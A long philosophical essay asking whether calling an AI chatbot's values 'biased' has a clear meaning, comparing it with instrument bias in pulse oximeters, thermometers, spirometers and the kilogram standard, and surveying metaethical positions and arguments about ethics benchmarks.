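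David Enoch defends non-naturalist realism, the view that moral facts are real but no science could describe them. Part of his case rests on how we handle conflict. If two friends can't agree whether to play tennis or see a film, they should compromise or toss a coin, because only their preferences are at stake. But they shouldn't toss a coin if one of them wants to torture a cat and the other objects. Enoch thinks this difference is hard to explain if morality is just another set of preferences. Opponents may answer that we can care much more about cats than about tennis without any moral fact being involved. If Enoch is right, "biased values" has as definite a meaning as "biased oximeter", though it is still hard to explain how anyone could know the moral facts.

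In 1952, Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it, so rightness depends on an imaginary person's reactions rather than on independent moral facts. The observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine how everyone is affected, and is impartial, calm and consistent, but is otherwise a normal human being. "Biased values" can then naturally mean values that an impartial judge would not share. The standard is also independent of the critic, since no critic is ideal. But Richard Brandt argued that two ideal observers might react differently to the same case. If one still prized candour and the other family harmony, we could not use the theory to decide which chatbot was right.

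Sharon Street, a constructivist, thinks that what a person has reason to do follows from that person's own values and the non-moral facts. A man who values his health and lights a cigarette may be making a mistake by his own standard. But Street accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula, who valued torturing people above everything else and had no conflicting values, would have good reason to torture them. On this view, a critic could accuse an AI model of departing from its own deeper values, if a model has the kind of standpoint Street has in mind. If all the model's values, including the deepest, consistently favoured one group, the critic would have to appeal to her own standpoint or somebody else's. Kantian constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard hope to avoid this by showing that some values follow from every possible standpoint.

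Gilbert Harman argued in 1975 that moral demands arise from implicit agreements within groups, much like bargains. He used this to explain why most people think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to help. Rich and poor both gain from a rule against harm, but the rich would not agree to a strong rule about helping, so they settled on a strong rule against harm and a weak one about aid. Harman later compared moral claims to claims about motion. A train passenger is still relative to the train and moving relative to the track, and there is no further question of whether she is *really* moving. Similarly, "this model's values are biased" would be incomplete without specifying whose agreement the values are judged by. A critic could be wrong about what her community's agreement requires, but she would have no neutral standard for choosing between her community's agreement and another's.

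Expressivists think that moral claims express attitudes instead of describing facts. For Allan Gibbard, judging that telling the truth is the thing to do in some situation is roughly planning to tell it if in that situation. On this view, someone who calls a model's values biased is rejecting them, not reporting a measurement. Simon Blackburn's quasi-realism adds that we may still call moral claims true. He would say that kicking dogs is wrong even if everybody approves of it, because he opposes it in all circumstances, including those where people have come to like it. A quasi-realist critic can therefore insist that a model's values would be wrong even if she agreed with them, but the standard she judges them by still depends on her own moral attitudes.

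Blackburn needs to explain what someone means when she says her own moral views could be wrong. His answer is that she would change her mind if she became better informed, more sensitive and so on. Andy Egan objects that she might keep some of her views through every change she would count as an improvement. She could then describe other people's most stable moral views as mistaken, but couldn't make sense of her own being mistaken. If Egan is right, quasi-realism gives her a standard that sounds independent but applies less strictly to her than to everyone else.

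J. L. Mackie held that people who make moral claims are trying to state objective facts, but that no such facts exist. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), he argued that these facts would be utterly unlike anything else we know of, since being aware of them would have to give us a reason to act. On his error theory, a chatbot's priorities are neither objectively right nor objectively wrong. But Mackie accepted judgments made by standards that people have set up for a purpose. He mentions sheepdog trials, in which the judges' decisions can be fair or unfair by the rules of the contest. An error theorist could similarly say that a model is biased by the standard of the document its developers wrote for it, while denying that morality requires anyone to adopt that document.

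| Position | Possible standard | Independent of the critic? | "Biased values" would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalist realism (Railton, Boyd) | Facts about people's interests and needs | Yes | Values that consistently misjudge those interests or needs |
| Non-naturalist realism (Enoch) | Moral facts outside science | Yes | Values that consistently depart from those facts |
| Ideal observer (Firth) | The approval of an informed, impartial judge | Yes, if ideal judges agree | Values such a judge would not share |
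| Constructivism (Street) | What follows from someone's own values | Only if the standpoint isn't the critic's | Values that conflict with the rest of that standpoint |
| Relativism (Harman) | A group's implicit agreement | Of her opinion, but not of every group | Values that depart from one group's agreement |
| Expressivism (Blackburn, Gibbard) | None outside moral attitudes | She may say so, but only as a moral claim | Values she rejects as partial |
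| Error theory (Mackie) | No moral one, though people can set up others | Rules may be, once someone has set them up | Nothing true about objective morality; possibly a breach of chosen rules |

A critic could be mistaken about a model's bias even if realism is false. Firth's ideal observer might disagree with her, and so might someone who carefully studied what her community agrees on. But she can't choose whichever position suits her complaint. If she defends her standard as an objective fact, but says it holds "by the lights of my community" when someone asks for evidence, she has replaced her original charge with a weaker one.

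### When the standard is a range

Realists and ideal observer theorists often write as if each moral question had one right answer. Value pluralists, such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, doubt that every moral question does. As Queloz (2025) describes their view in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, there are many distinct values, such as liberty, equality, honesty and kindness, and they can conflict even within one person's life. No common unit or fixed order of priority resolves every conflict, so we should not expect the truths about these values to fit together neatly.

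Even so, some sets of values can be worse than others. Ruth Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", a fourth possibility besides the first being better than, worse than or equal to the second. If careers in philosophy and consulting were exactly equal for someone, a tiny rise in the consultant's salary should make consulting the better choice. It usually doesn't, but the careers can still be compared, since a miserable enough job in either field would be worse than a good one in the other.

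A simple model shows what pluralism does to a charge of bias. Suppose that a political adviser may reasonably give liberty any weight from 0.3 to 0.7, with the rest going to equality. A city council asks three chatbots to compare policies on school places. The first gives liberty a weight of 0.35, the second 0.65 and the third 0.9. Each scores a policy as

score = w × liberty + (1 − w) × equality

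where w is the weight on liberty. The council offers them two choices, first between policies A and B, and then between C and D.

| Policy | Liberty | Equality | Score at w = 0.35 | Score at w = 0.65 | Score at w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 4.75 | 6.25 | 7.5 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 5.95 | 5.05 | 4.3 |
| C | 9 | 1 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 8.2 |
| D | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The first chatbot prefers B to A, and the other two prefer A to B. Neither preference is wrong, because the preference switches at a weight of 0.5, in the middle of the acceptable range. Between C and D, the preference switches at 0.75, so every acceptable weight favours D. Only the third chatbot is wrong here, because it picks C.

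The difference between two chatbots doesn't show whether either is in error. The first two are 0.30 apart and both are acceptable, while the second and third are only 0.25 apart and the third is in error. A critic who looked only at differences would therefore find fault with the wrong pair. Error should be measured from the nearest limit of the acceptable range, which puts the third chatbot's error at 0.2. Measuring from the middle of the range would raise that to 0.4 and give the first two an error of 0.15 each, though both are acceptable.

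The range differs from the tolerance that regulators allow an oximeter, because there is no exact weight that the chatbot at 0.35 has missed. An oximeter that reads 92% when the true saturation is 93% is close enough for most purposes, but it is still off by a point.

The example simplifies pluralism. A pluralist who denies that liberty and equality share a common unit would object to adding up their scores, and would expect the acceptable balance to vary from one situation to another. The limits would probably be blurred too, since it is hard to believe that 0.70 is reasonable and 0.71 is not. A pluralist also has to defend the limits, because if the highest reasonable weight on liberty were 0.6, the second chatbot would be wrong as well. Pluralism doesn't explain what makes a limit correct, so a pluralist still has to rely on one of the metaethical positions. Pluralism is compatible with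 realism, as Queloz notes, because moral reality might contain several conflicting values. Many utilitarians would reject the range altogether, because they think the right weight is whatever leads to the most well-being.

### Could anyone build a benchmark for ethics?

AI researchers usually compare models with a benchmark, a set of test questions and a way of scoring the answers. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) argue that a benchmark for ethics is impossible.

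One of their targets is the Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars whose brakes have failed. Players chose whom the car should spare: more people or fewer, the young or the old, pedestrians crossing legally or jaywalkers. A developer could score a new model by how closely it matched the average player, but the score would measure only agreement with the players, and a car shouldn't necessarily do what most people say they want. The questions are also poor test items because philosophers design moral dilemmas to bring out conflicts between theories, which makes them the cases least likely to have a correct answer available.

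LaCroix and Luccioni then argue that better questions would not help. An ethics benchmark needs correct answers to moral questions, and they think this presupposes moral realism, which philosophers dispute. If realism is false, there is nothing for the answers to be correct about. They consider the objection that a computer can learn to recognise unicorns although unicorns don't exist. They reply that pictures of unicorns do exist, and people agree about what counts as one. If there are no moral facts, we could collect only data about preferences or conventions, and a test based on those would not test ethics.

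They also argue that a benchmark would fail even if realism were true, because no set of questions can include the world's endless rare situations. A model that misplays an unfamiliar chess position only loses a game, but one that mishandles an unfamiliar moral situation could hurt someone.

LaCroix and Luccioni's criticism of the Moral Machine is convincing, but their general argument doesn't show that an ethics benchmark is impossible. They say they aren't trying to decide whether moral realism is true, so they can conclude only that nobody is entitled to assume that such a benchmark works. Their choice between objective facts and mere conventions also leaves out positions like Firth's, which judges moral claims by what an ideal observer would approve of rather than by anyone's actual opinions.

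The argument from rare situations is too strong, because it would apply equally to tests of oximeters on healthy volunteers, which don't cover critically ill patients. An oximeter that passes those tests shouldn't be trusted everywhere, but the tests still measure its accuracy on the volunteers. Similarly, an ethics benchmark with sound answers could reveal a model's errors in the cases it covered, even if a perfect score would not prove that the model was ethical.

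Some answers may be sound enough to use in a test. According to nearly every moral theory, a chatbot does wrong if it helps a swindler empty a pensioner's bank account. In the pluralist example, a person doesn't need to know the ideal weight on liberty to fault a chatbot for choosing C over D. A test of such cases would miss most of what people argue about, and an error theorist would still deny that it measured morality. But if people with very different moral views could defend the same answers, the test would reflect more than its designers' preferences.

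LaCroix and Luccioni recommend that researchers talk about a model's "values" instead of its "ethics", because values are "unambiguously relative" and the word makes us ask whose values they are. That is a useful question, and a critic who answers it has at least named a standard. But the fact that values always belong to someone doesn't show that they can't be mistaken, since beliefs always belong to someone too, and they can be mistaken.

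### Could a model correct its own values?

If people can't supply all the right answers, perhaps a model could work out the rest from the ones it has. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested something like this for knowledge in general. He describes a "relatively simple web of truth" that connects true statements but not lies. Queloz asks whether moral truths belong to such a web.

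He borrows an illustration from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. Suppose a noughts-and-crosses grid contains a single cross. If we know that it isn't in the top row, the bottom row or the right-hand square of the middle row, we can work out that it isn't in the right-hand column. Logical connections like this between facts let a model fill gaps in its training text. They also help it find errors, as a detective can expose several lying witnesses because their story eventually conflicts with something he knows to be true.

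Queloz thinks values often aren't consistent in this way. If a map puts Paris both east and west of Prague, one of the entries must be wrong. But a doctor who thinks honesty requires her to tell a patient the truth, and kindness requires her not to, may have made no mistake. She has to decide which matters more in this case, and whichever she chooses, she may reasonably regret what she gave up. A model that treated her conflict as an error and removed one side of it would understand morality less well. If pluralists are right, a model can't rely on consistency to correct its values as it might to correct its beliefs about geography.

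The argument is more convincing about gaps between moral claims than about contradictions. "Honesty counts in favour of telling him" and "kindness counts against it" are consistent, just as "the train is fast" and "the train is expensive" are. But the model can't infer from them what the doctor should do overall, and this is enough for much of Queloz's case. Even so, the symmetry norm gives moral claims some structure, so if a model recommends candour for one patient and deception for a relevantly similar one, the difference usually needs explaining.

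Queloz considers whether a model could do better if its developers trained it to recognise conflicts. One such model, Kaleido, takes a situation like lying to protect a friend's feelings, lists the values involved, such as honesty and the friend's well-being, and scores how relevant each one is. The list may remind a user of something she had overlooked. But Kaleido learned from examples that another model, GPT-4, wrote, and its developers acknowledge that this makes the scores closer to predictions of which values GPT-4 would mention. A value may therefore score highly because it often comes up in such situations, even if it matters very little in this one.

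He also cites a study by Dillion and colleagues, in which people rated moral advice from the model GPT-4o as more trustworthy and more correct than advice from the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". The study measured readers' opinions of the advice, and readers can prefer bad advice, so it doesn't show that models do well at ethics even if moral truth is not systematic.

Queloz's last argument applies even to a model that gets all the relevant considerations right. Someone choosing between philosophy and consulting may know everything about both careers and still have to decide what matters most to her. Queloz thinks she can take advice but can't hand the decision over, because in making it she is partly finding out who she is. Suppose that in such a choice she would give freedom a weight of 0.35 and security 0.65, her chatbot would do the reverse, and both weightings are reasonable.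 If the chatbot presents its weighting as the correct one and she follows it, she will have acted on its values instead of her own, even though its values aren't mistaken.

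## Is the standard behind an instrument as independent as it looks?

A defender of the analogy could answer that the standard for an instrument is no more independent than the standard for values. Nobody has ever compared an oximeter's reading directly with a patient's true oxygen level. Doctors compare it with a co-oximeter, technicians check the co-oximeter with prepared samples, and whoever prepared the samples trusted some other instrument. The chain ends with people who agreed to rely on something. If such an agreement is enough to justify calling an oximeter biased, the defender says, it should also be enough to justify calling values biased.

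This is the best defence the analogy has, and much of it is correct.

### The instrument behind the arterial sample

The FDA's *Performance Evaluation of Pulse Oximeters* (2024) describes measuring saturation in drawn arterial blood as direct, but the co-oximeter used for this infers oxygen from the colour of haemoglobin, just as the fingertip device does. The co-oximeter shines light of many wavelengths through the blood and records how much gets through at each one. Every form of haemoglobin absorbs light in its own pattern, so software can work out how much of each form the sample contains.

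People also have to choose which definition of saturation to use. Suppose that out of every 100 haemoglobin molecules in a smoker's blood, 90 carry oxygen, 5 could carry it but don't, and carbon monoxide blocks the other 5. Functional saturation ignores the blocked molecules and comes to 90/95, or 94.7%. Fractional saturation counts them and comes to 90%. An oximeter that showed 95% would be about right by the functional definition and five points too high by the fractional one. Martin and colleagues reasonably chose functional saturation.

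Co-oximeters have errors of their own. Researchers ran 72 arterial samples from 12 healthy volunteers through pairs of identical co-oximeters from five manufacturers. Two machines of the same model disagreed by up to 2.6 points when saturation was about 97%, and by up to 4.6 points when it was about 75%. The researchers compared the machines with each other because they could not know the true values. Nonin, which makes oximeters, tells customers in *accuracy bias and variability in pulse oximeter readings* that two accurate devices may differ because their makers calibrated them with different co-oximeters. Nonin has a commercial interest in excusing such differences, but a device does inherit the errors of whatever its makers calibrated it against.

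The disagreements between co-oximeters are larger than the gap of 0.6 to 1.5 points that Martin and colleagues found between skin tones. This may seem to ruin the case against the oximeter, but it doesn't. Random disagreement shrinks when researchers average thousands of pairs, and a constant error in the co-oximeter cancels out of the comparison. If the co-oximeter reads *e* points too high for everyone, then

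measured gap = (bias in dark skin − e) − (bias in light skin − e) = bias in dark skin − bias in light skin

If an oximeter's true bias is 2.5 points in dark skin and 1 point in light skin, and the co-oximeter used as the standard reads 1 point too high, researchers will report biases of 1.5 and 0. Both figures are 1 point too low, but the difference between them is correct. The co-oximeter's error cancels only if it is the same for both groups, which is plausible because the blood in a co-oximeter has no skin around it. The two instruments share a physical principle but not the suspected fault, and a standard only needs to be independent of the error people are looking for.

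### Reference values that people agreed on

In the JCGM's official vocabulary of metrology, a note to entry 2.17, on systematic error, allows the reference value to be a true value, the measured value of a standard with negligible uncertainty, or a conventional value, which people attribute to a quantity by agreement for a given purpose. Under the *measurement error* entry, people can know an instrument's error relative to a standard or a conventional value, but not relative to the true value. Every published figure for an oximeter's bias is therefore relative to a reference that people chose to trust.

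The JCGM's examples include the standard acceleration of free fall, 9.80665 metres per second squared. Real gravity varies from about 9.78 at the equator to 9.83 at the poles, and nobody treats a local difference from the standard as an error. The standard exists so that engineers in different places can use the same value in their calculations.

Another example is the Josephson constant, which links voltage to frequency in certain superconducting circuits. In 1990, metrologists agreed to use 483,597.9 gigahertz per volt so that laboratories could compare their voltages. The 2019 revision of the international units drew on better measurements and put the constant at about 483,597.85, so the agreed figure had been off by about one part in ten million. Unlike a rule to drive on the left, the agreed figure was also an estimate, so measurement could show that it was slightly wrong.

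Mass gives the defender a better example. Until 2019, a metal cylinder kept near Paris weighed one kilogram by definition, so it could not be too light. Metrologists then redefined the kilogram by fixing the value of the Planck constant, a quantity from quantum physics, and laboratories now have to produce a kilogram by experiment. Their experiments don't agree closely enough, so the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) coordinates a consensus value. BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented* (2026) gives the latest value, which took effect on 1 March 2026. By that value, the old cylinder is 12 micrograms lighter than a kilogram.

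The figure of 12 micrograms came from both measurement and a committee decision. BIPM's *Calculation of the Consensus Value for the Kilogram 2026* (2026) lists three international comparisons, which put the cylinder 18.8, 15.2 and 10.7 micrograms below a kilogram. The average is 14.9, so the agreed method would have given 15. But the previous consensus was 7, and the committee had a policy of limiting each change to 5 micrograms, if necessary, to keep the world's mass scale stable. After a review, it settled on 12.

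This is a very clear case of people adjusting a standard to suit themselves, but the adjustment was only 3 micrograms, or three billionths of a kilogram, and the standard uncertainty of the consensus value is 20 micrograms. The committee had a choice only within the small range the experiments left open. It couldn't have declared the cylinder a gram too light, because that would have conflicted with every participating laboratory's measurements.

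Metrologists also disagree about words. At the JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the group revising the vocabulary reported that it had failed to agree with a sister group on a new definition of "measurement uncertainty". It kept the existing definition in its draft, and the disagreement did not require any laboratory to change a reading.

### Checking a thermometer before anyone knows the temperature

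The kilogram committee could draw on three centuries of physics. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang asks how people checked new instruments at the beginning, when they had no trustworthy one to compare them with.

Early makers put a tube of liquid in freezing water and marked the level as 0, put it in boiling water and marked 100, and divided the space between the marks evenly. This works if the liquid expands evenly. NYU lecture notes on Chang's book show how thermometers filled with three different liquids would read in the same baths:

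| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Mercury and water thermometers agree at 0 and 100 only because their makers marked them that way. In a bath where the mercury thermometer reads 50, the water one reads 26. To find out whether mercury expands evenly, we would have to plot its volume against temperature, and for that we would need a thermometer we already trusted. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. We infer a quantity we can't observe directly from one we can, using a law that connects the two, but we can't test that law without already knowing the quantity we're trying to infer.

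In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc tried to find an independent check on thermometers by mixing water. He reasoned that equal amounts at 0 and 100 degrees should mix to 50 degrees, and the mercury thermometer gave the closest reading. But he had assumed that water takes the same amount of heat to warm by each degree, and testing that assumption also required a thermometer.

In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without relying on a trusted thermometer or a law of expansion. This gave physicists an alternative to picking one liquid as the standard or saying that each liquid defines its own temperature. Regnault built thermometers of the same type in different ways and checked whether they agreed. A bath can't have two temperatures at once, so if two mercury thermometers give different readings in it, at least one of them is wrong.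 He found that mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass gave increasingly different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed closely even when he changed the density of the air inside.

Regnault therefore preferred air, but he hadn't proved it was right, since instruments can agree and all be wrong. As the NYU notes point out, he did not establish that air expands evenly. His comparisons also went up to only about 340°C. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that, for Chang, no final proof was available. Regnault could always have varied something else, and at some point he had to judge that the agreement was good enough to build on.

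Critics of the potter Josiah Wedgwood had to rely on agreement even more. Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by the shrinkage of clay pieces, and his scale put the melting point of silver at 4,717°F, compared with the modern figure of about 1,763°F. His critics used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. Chang concluded, in the words of the NYU notes, that each of their standards was "as poorly established as Wedgwood's own", and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other. The critics turned out to be much closer to the truth.

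Such work makes progress through what Chang calls epistemic iteration. The HPS Podcast describes this as starting from an imperfect position and using the results of inquiry to correct it. People first trusted thermometers because the liquid rose when things felt hotter. But if someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in a bowl of lukewarm water, it will feel cool to the first hand and warm to the second. She will believe the thermometer, which gives one temperature, over the sense of touch that first gave people a reason to trust thermometers.

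All of this required tests that a thermometer could fail, but it didn't require a theory-free ground truth. Mercury failed one test that used only thermometers.

### Checking the senses with the senses

The philosopher William Alston found the same circularity at a more basic level, in sense perception. Suppose a woman wants to know whether her senses are reliable. She sees on a clock that it is noon, then checks by asking a friend or looking at her phone. Even if this check and a thousand others succeed, she has to use her senses to hear the friend or see the phone. Alston called this epistemic circularity. Her argument doesn't include its conclusion among its premises, but she can't get the premises without relying on her senses.

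A method can easily pass a test that relies on the method itself. A fortune-teller could use her crystal ball to judge whether its earlier answers were true, and it might score 100%. Alston still thought it reasonable to keep using well-established ways of forming beliefs unless we find something wrong with them, and he thought this could extend to religious experience. A defender of the analogy can extend it to moral judgement. People can check moral judgements only against other moral judgements, but they also check their eyesight using their eyes and ears, and they still rely on it to read clocks.

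Alston gives the defender a fair point, since it would be unreasonable to demand a kind of proof for morality that we don't demand for eyesight. But he also saw that perception supports itself in ways that could have failed. Astronomers use their eyes to collect data, predict the next eclipse, and then check the prediction by looking, and it could easily turn out wrong. The fortune-teller's ball isn't tested in this way, because nothing the fortune-teller sees in it could count against its reliability.

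So the circularity in both moral judgement and measurement isn't enough to give them equal standing. We have to ask how easily a check on moral judgement can fail.

### A correct volume and a disputed norm

The spirometer, which measures how much air a patient breathes out, is an intermediate case between a thermometer and a set of values. In *Materialized Oppression in Medical Tools and Technologies*, the philosophers Liao and Carbonell say that the pulse oximeter is biased because it doesn't deliberately take account of race, while the spirometer is biased because it does.

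The volume of air a patient breathes out means little by itself, since a healthy tall man breathes out more than a healthy short one. A spirometer therefore gives the volume as a percentage of the volume predicted for someone of the patient's age, sex, height and race. Liao and Carbonell report that manufacturers in the United States programmed spirometers to lower the prediction by 10–15% for Black patients and 4–6% for Asian patients.

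A Black man might breathe out 3.4 litres when the prediction for a white man of the same age and height is 4.5. Without a correction for race, he has 76% of the predicted volume. A correction of 13.2%, which researchers proposed in 1974 from data on asbestos workers, lowers the prediction to 3.9 litres and raises his score to 87%. If his doctor treats anything under 80% as abnormal, a common rule of thumb, the same 3.4 litres is abnormal without the correction and normal with it.

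Defenders of the correction argued that doctors should compare patients with others in the same group. Liao and Carbonell reply that a group's average may already include the effects of dirty air, hard work and poverty. If everyone in a village has breathed coal dust for thirty years, the average lung there is damaged, and a doctor who uses it as the norm will tell sick people that they are fine. Liao and Carbonell describe a similar case in South Wales, where British researchers helping to settle coal miners' compensation claims suggested that a "Welsh racial factor" might explain the miners' poor results. The researchers later dropped the idea, but Liao and Carbonell point out that governments and employers had a financial interest in explanations that didn't blame the dust.

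This history doesn't settle which norm is right, because a norm can have a shameful origin and still predict illness well. But doctors who want a norm that identifies patients who will get worse can follow patients for years and see which norm does it better. Liao and Carbonell cite research that found no evidence that race-specific predictions match patients' prognosis better, and some evidence that they match it worse. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended a single set of equations for everyone.

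Using a single set of equations is also a choice. Because the set averages over several populations, it predicts lower lung function for white patients than their old equations did, so a white miner with borderline lungs could lose a diagnosis and perhaps compensation. Following patients for years may show which norm best predicts illness, but not how sick a miner should have to be to receive compensation.

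Disputes about a chatbot's values mostly resemble the dispute about the predicted 4.5 litres. Anyone can count how often a chatbot recommends telling a dying patient the truth, and get 80%. That figure is like the measured 3.4 litres. The critic and the developer disagree about what the figure should be. Doctors could test the 4.5 because they already agreed that they wanted to detect illness. The critic and the developer may not share an aim, since a disagreement about values is often a disagreement about what to aim at.

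The oximeter has a simpler remedy. Liao and Carbonell describe an ear oximeter, sold by Hewlett-Packard in the 1960s and 1970s, that was designed for a variety of skin tones and that users could calibrate with a drop of the patient's own blood. This remedy wouldn't work for a spirometer, because a blood sample can't show which norm to use.

### Could reflective equilibrium work as calibration?

If values have anything like calibration, the best candidate is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls made famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In this method, people adjust their moral principles and their judgements about cases to each other until they cohere. A doctor might begin with the principle that she should always tell patients the truth. Then she imagines a frightened man who asks, moments before an emergency operation, what his chances are. She feels sure that she shouldn't recite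 the statistics. She can give up that judgement, or change the principle so that she may wait until he asks again. Either way, she then tries the result on another case.

This looks a lot like epistemic iteration, because the doctor starts from something imperfect and uses part of it to correct the rest. It also looks like fitting a curve, with judgements about cases as the data and a principle as the line through them. The doctor sometimes decides that a strong feeling was only squeamishness, much as people who calibrate instruments sometimes throw out a reading far from the line.

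Richard Brandt objected that making a set of prejudices consistent doesn't make them true. In 2010, Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath strengthened the objection by imagining someone whose considered judgement is that people are morally required to kill at random now and then. He could follow the method perfectly, adjusting everything else to fit this judgement, and still hold it at the end. Norman Daniels had proposed a wider version of the method, in which people also test their principles against other moral theories and what they know about psychology and society. That would catch more mistakes, but the person in Kelly and McGrath's example could accept all of psychology and still believe that random killing is required.

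Regnault compared thermometers with one another, because a single thermometer always agrees with itself. Similarly, one person reaching reflective equilibrium doesn't test her moral views, because she can always make them coherent by adjusting something. A version of Regnault's test would take people who start with different moral views, let each of them reflect as thoroughly as possible, and see whether their views converge. It is possible to fail this test, because the views might still differ.

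Nobody has run the test properly, but professional philosophers come fairly close to its conditions, and they don't agree. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, their support split roughly evenly among the three main families of ethical theory, which judge acts by their consequences, by duties or by the virtues they express. They agreed much more about particular cases. Most would turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, and most would refuse to push a man off a bridge to stop it.

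A thermometer maker who got results like these would say the method was promising in places but not yet ready for general use. A pluralist about value might say she had expected several end points, so finding different ones doesn't count against the method. The problem with this answer is that she would have said the same about almost any result.

### Did evolution set the scale?

In 2006, Sharon Street argued that natural selection shaped the judgements that go into reflective equilibrium, and that this is a problem for the view that moral truths are independent of us. For example, most people believe they should look after their own children before strangers'. Ancestors who felt that way left more descendants, whether or not the belief was true. Charles Darwin suggested that if people were raised like hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

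Street then gives the realist two options. The first is that selection had nothing to do with moral truth, in which case it would be a coincidence if our values came anywhere near it, like a boat reaching Bermuda steered only by wind and tides. The second is that selection favoured people who could perceive moral truths, but this is a worse scientific explanation than the simpler one, that parents who care for their children have more children who survive. By contrast, people who couldn't perceive cliffs would have left few descendants, and it's hard to explain why without mentioning the cliffs.

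If Street is right, our moral judgement is like a thermometer whose maker chose the numbers on the scale by what would sell rather than by temperature. Street's own solution is to deny that there are moral truths independent of our values. Someone who wants to keep the analogy with the oximeter can't accept that solution, because the blood oxygen level an oximeter measures is independent of its reading.

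Katia Vavova replied in 2014 that the argument depends on the kind of moral assumptions it requires us to put aside. To show that selection has led us away from the moral truth, a debunker has to compare the moral beliefs selection gave us with that truth. She can't do this if she may not assume anything about morality, not even that pain is bad. For all she knows, we should look after our own children first, as selection has led us to believe.

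The debunker could make the weaker claim that we have no independent reason to think we are reliable about morality. Vavova agrees, if "independent" means setting aside every moral belief we hold. But we also have no reason to trust our senses if we set aside everything we learned through them. The demand for an independent reason therefore gives us no more grounds to doubt our moral beliefs than to doubt our senses.

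Vavova's reply works, I think a realist may say, as a defence against wholesale doubt.

It doesn't show that our moral judgement is reliable, and it doesn't refute narrower debunking arguments. Suppose someone who already believes that strangers matter as much as neighbours learns that selection favoured people who distrusted outsiders. She then has good reason to doubt that her own distrust is justified. She is using one part of her moral outlook to correct another, as people used thermometers to correct their judgements of temperature by touch.

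Similarly, training that rewards a chatbot for whatever the raters liked leads it astray only where the raters liked the wrong things. A critic who distrusts the chatbot's values because of this training can't say where that happened without some moral view of her own.

### Four comparisons

The defender has a good case so far, since instruments and values both lack a theory-free starting point and people check both circularly. The parallel is weaker in how the checking works.

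An oximeter's reading depends causally on the oxygen in the patient's blood, so if she had less oxygen, the reading would normally be lower. In 1977, Gilbert Harman asked whether moral judgments depend on moral facts in a similar way. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks "there goes a proton", and the best explanation of her thought includes a proton. Someone who sees children set fire to a cat thinks that it is wrong, but Harman said we can explain his thought by the burning cat and his upbringing, without any additional fact of wrongness. Nicholas Sturgeon replied that we do cite moral facts as causes, for example when we say that Hitler did what he did because he was depraved. Naturalists like Railton identify what is good for people with facts about their interests. On their view, the moral case differs from the oximeter in degree, since a person's needs do affect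 what she says and does. On the other main positions it differs in kind, because either there are no independent moral facts or they cause nothing.

*Realization of the kilogram* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) compared kilograms from ten institutes. Six used Kibble balances, which balance an object's weight against an electromagnetic force, and a seventh used a related device called a joule balance. The other three used a nearly perfect sphere of silicon and worked out its mass from the atoms in it. A fault in a balance's magnet can't affect the silicon, so a shared mistake is unlikely to explain near agreement between the methods.

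Three laboratories with unrelated errors would rarely agree closely by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that each laboratory's error is equally likely to fall anywhere from 100 micrograms too low to 100 micrograms too high. The chance that all three results lie within 10 micrograms of each other is then about 0.7%. If the laboratories had all copied one faulty device, they would agree every time, however large the error.

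Moral judgements are more like the copied device. People can reason from principles, consider cases, or listen to someone from another tradition, but the same evolutionary history shaped everyone they might ask, and most traditions have borrowed from others. Agreement among several chatbots adds very little evidence if their developers trained them on much the same text. Still, traditions that developed mostly apart are partly independent, so this difference is one of degree, though a large one.

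Metrology and ethics have both reached only partial agreement. The kilogram experiments still differ by more than metrologists would like, while nearly everyone now condemns slavery, which many respectable people once defended. The two fields differ in how people treat the remaining disagreement. Stock and colleagues explain that the consensus value for the kilogram will stay in use until the committee responsible decides that the experiments agree well enough, so the laboratories know roughly what would let them stop using it. Nobody could write a similar plan for the conflict between candour and family harmony. Moral agreement can also come from conquest, trade or fashion, so we need to know how people reached it before we count it as evidence. These differences are also a matter of degree, since prestige has sometimes produced agreement in science.

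A sceptic must accept some results. Suppose a hospital manager thinks that low oxygen readings are usually faults in the device and tells nurses to ignore them. Patients turn blue and lose consciousness. He could insist that his eyes are deceiving him, and by Alston's argument, nobody could refute him without relying on eyesight. But he trusts his eyes when he drives home, so if he rejected what they show him here, he would have to give up almost everything else he believes.

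Moral sceptics sometimes face similar pressure. Many slaveholders claimed that slaves were incapable of learning, yet several American states made it a crime to teach them to read. Such laws made little sense if the claim was true, so an opponent could use them against it. But the pressure came from a factual belief that didn't fit the slaveholders' own behaviour. Street's consistent Caligula holds no such belief. He can agree that his victims are in agony and that he would hate to be in their place, and still see no reason to stop.

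This is a difference in kind. Even if the manager didn't care whether his patients lived, he would still have to accept that their oxygen was low. A realist such as Enoch can say that Caligula is still mistaken, and that being impossible to persuade doesn't make anyone right. That may be true, but the realist has no measurement to show Caligula.

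## Does "biased values" just mean values that differ from the critic's own?

If a critic has no measurement to show, a sceptic may suspect that she is only reporting a disagreement. People rarely complain that a chatbot is biased towards what they already believe. They complain when it ranks things differently from the way they would. The sceptic therefore proposes a translation:

"The model's values are biased" means "the model's values differ from mine."

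On the deflationary view, calling a model's values "biased" just means that they differ from the critic's own, so what counts as biased depends on who is speaking. If this is right, a critic can easily prove her charge by comparing the model's answers with hers, but the proof gives nobody else a reason to change the model.

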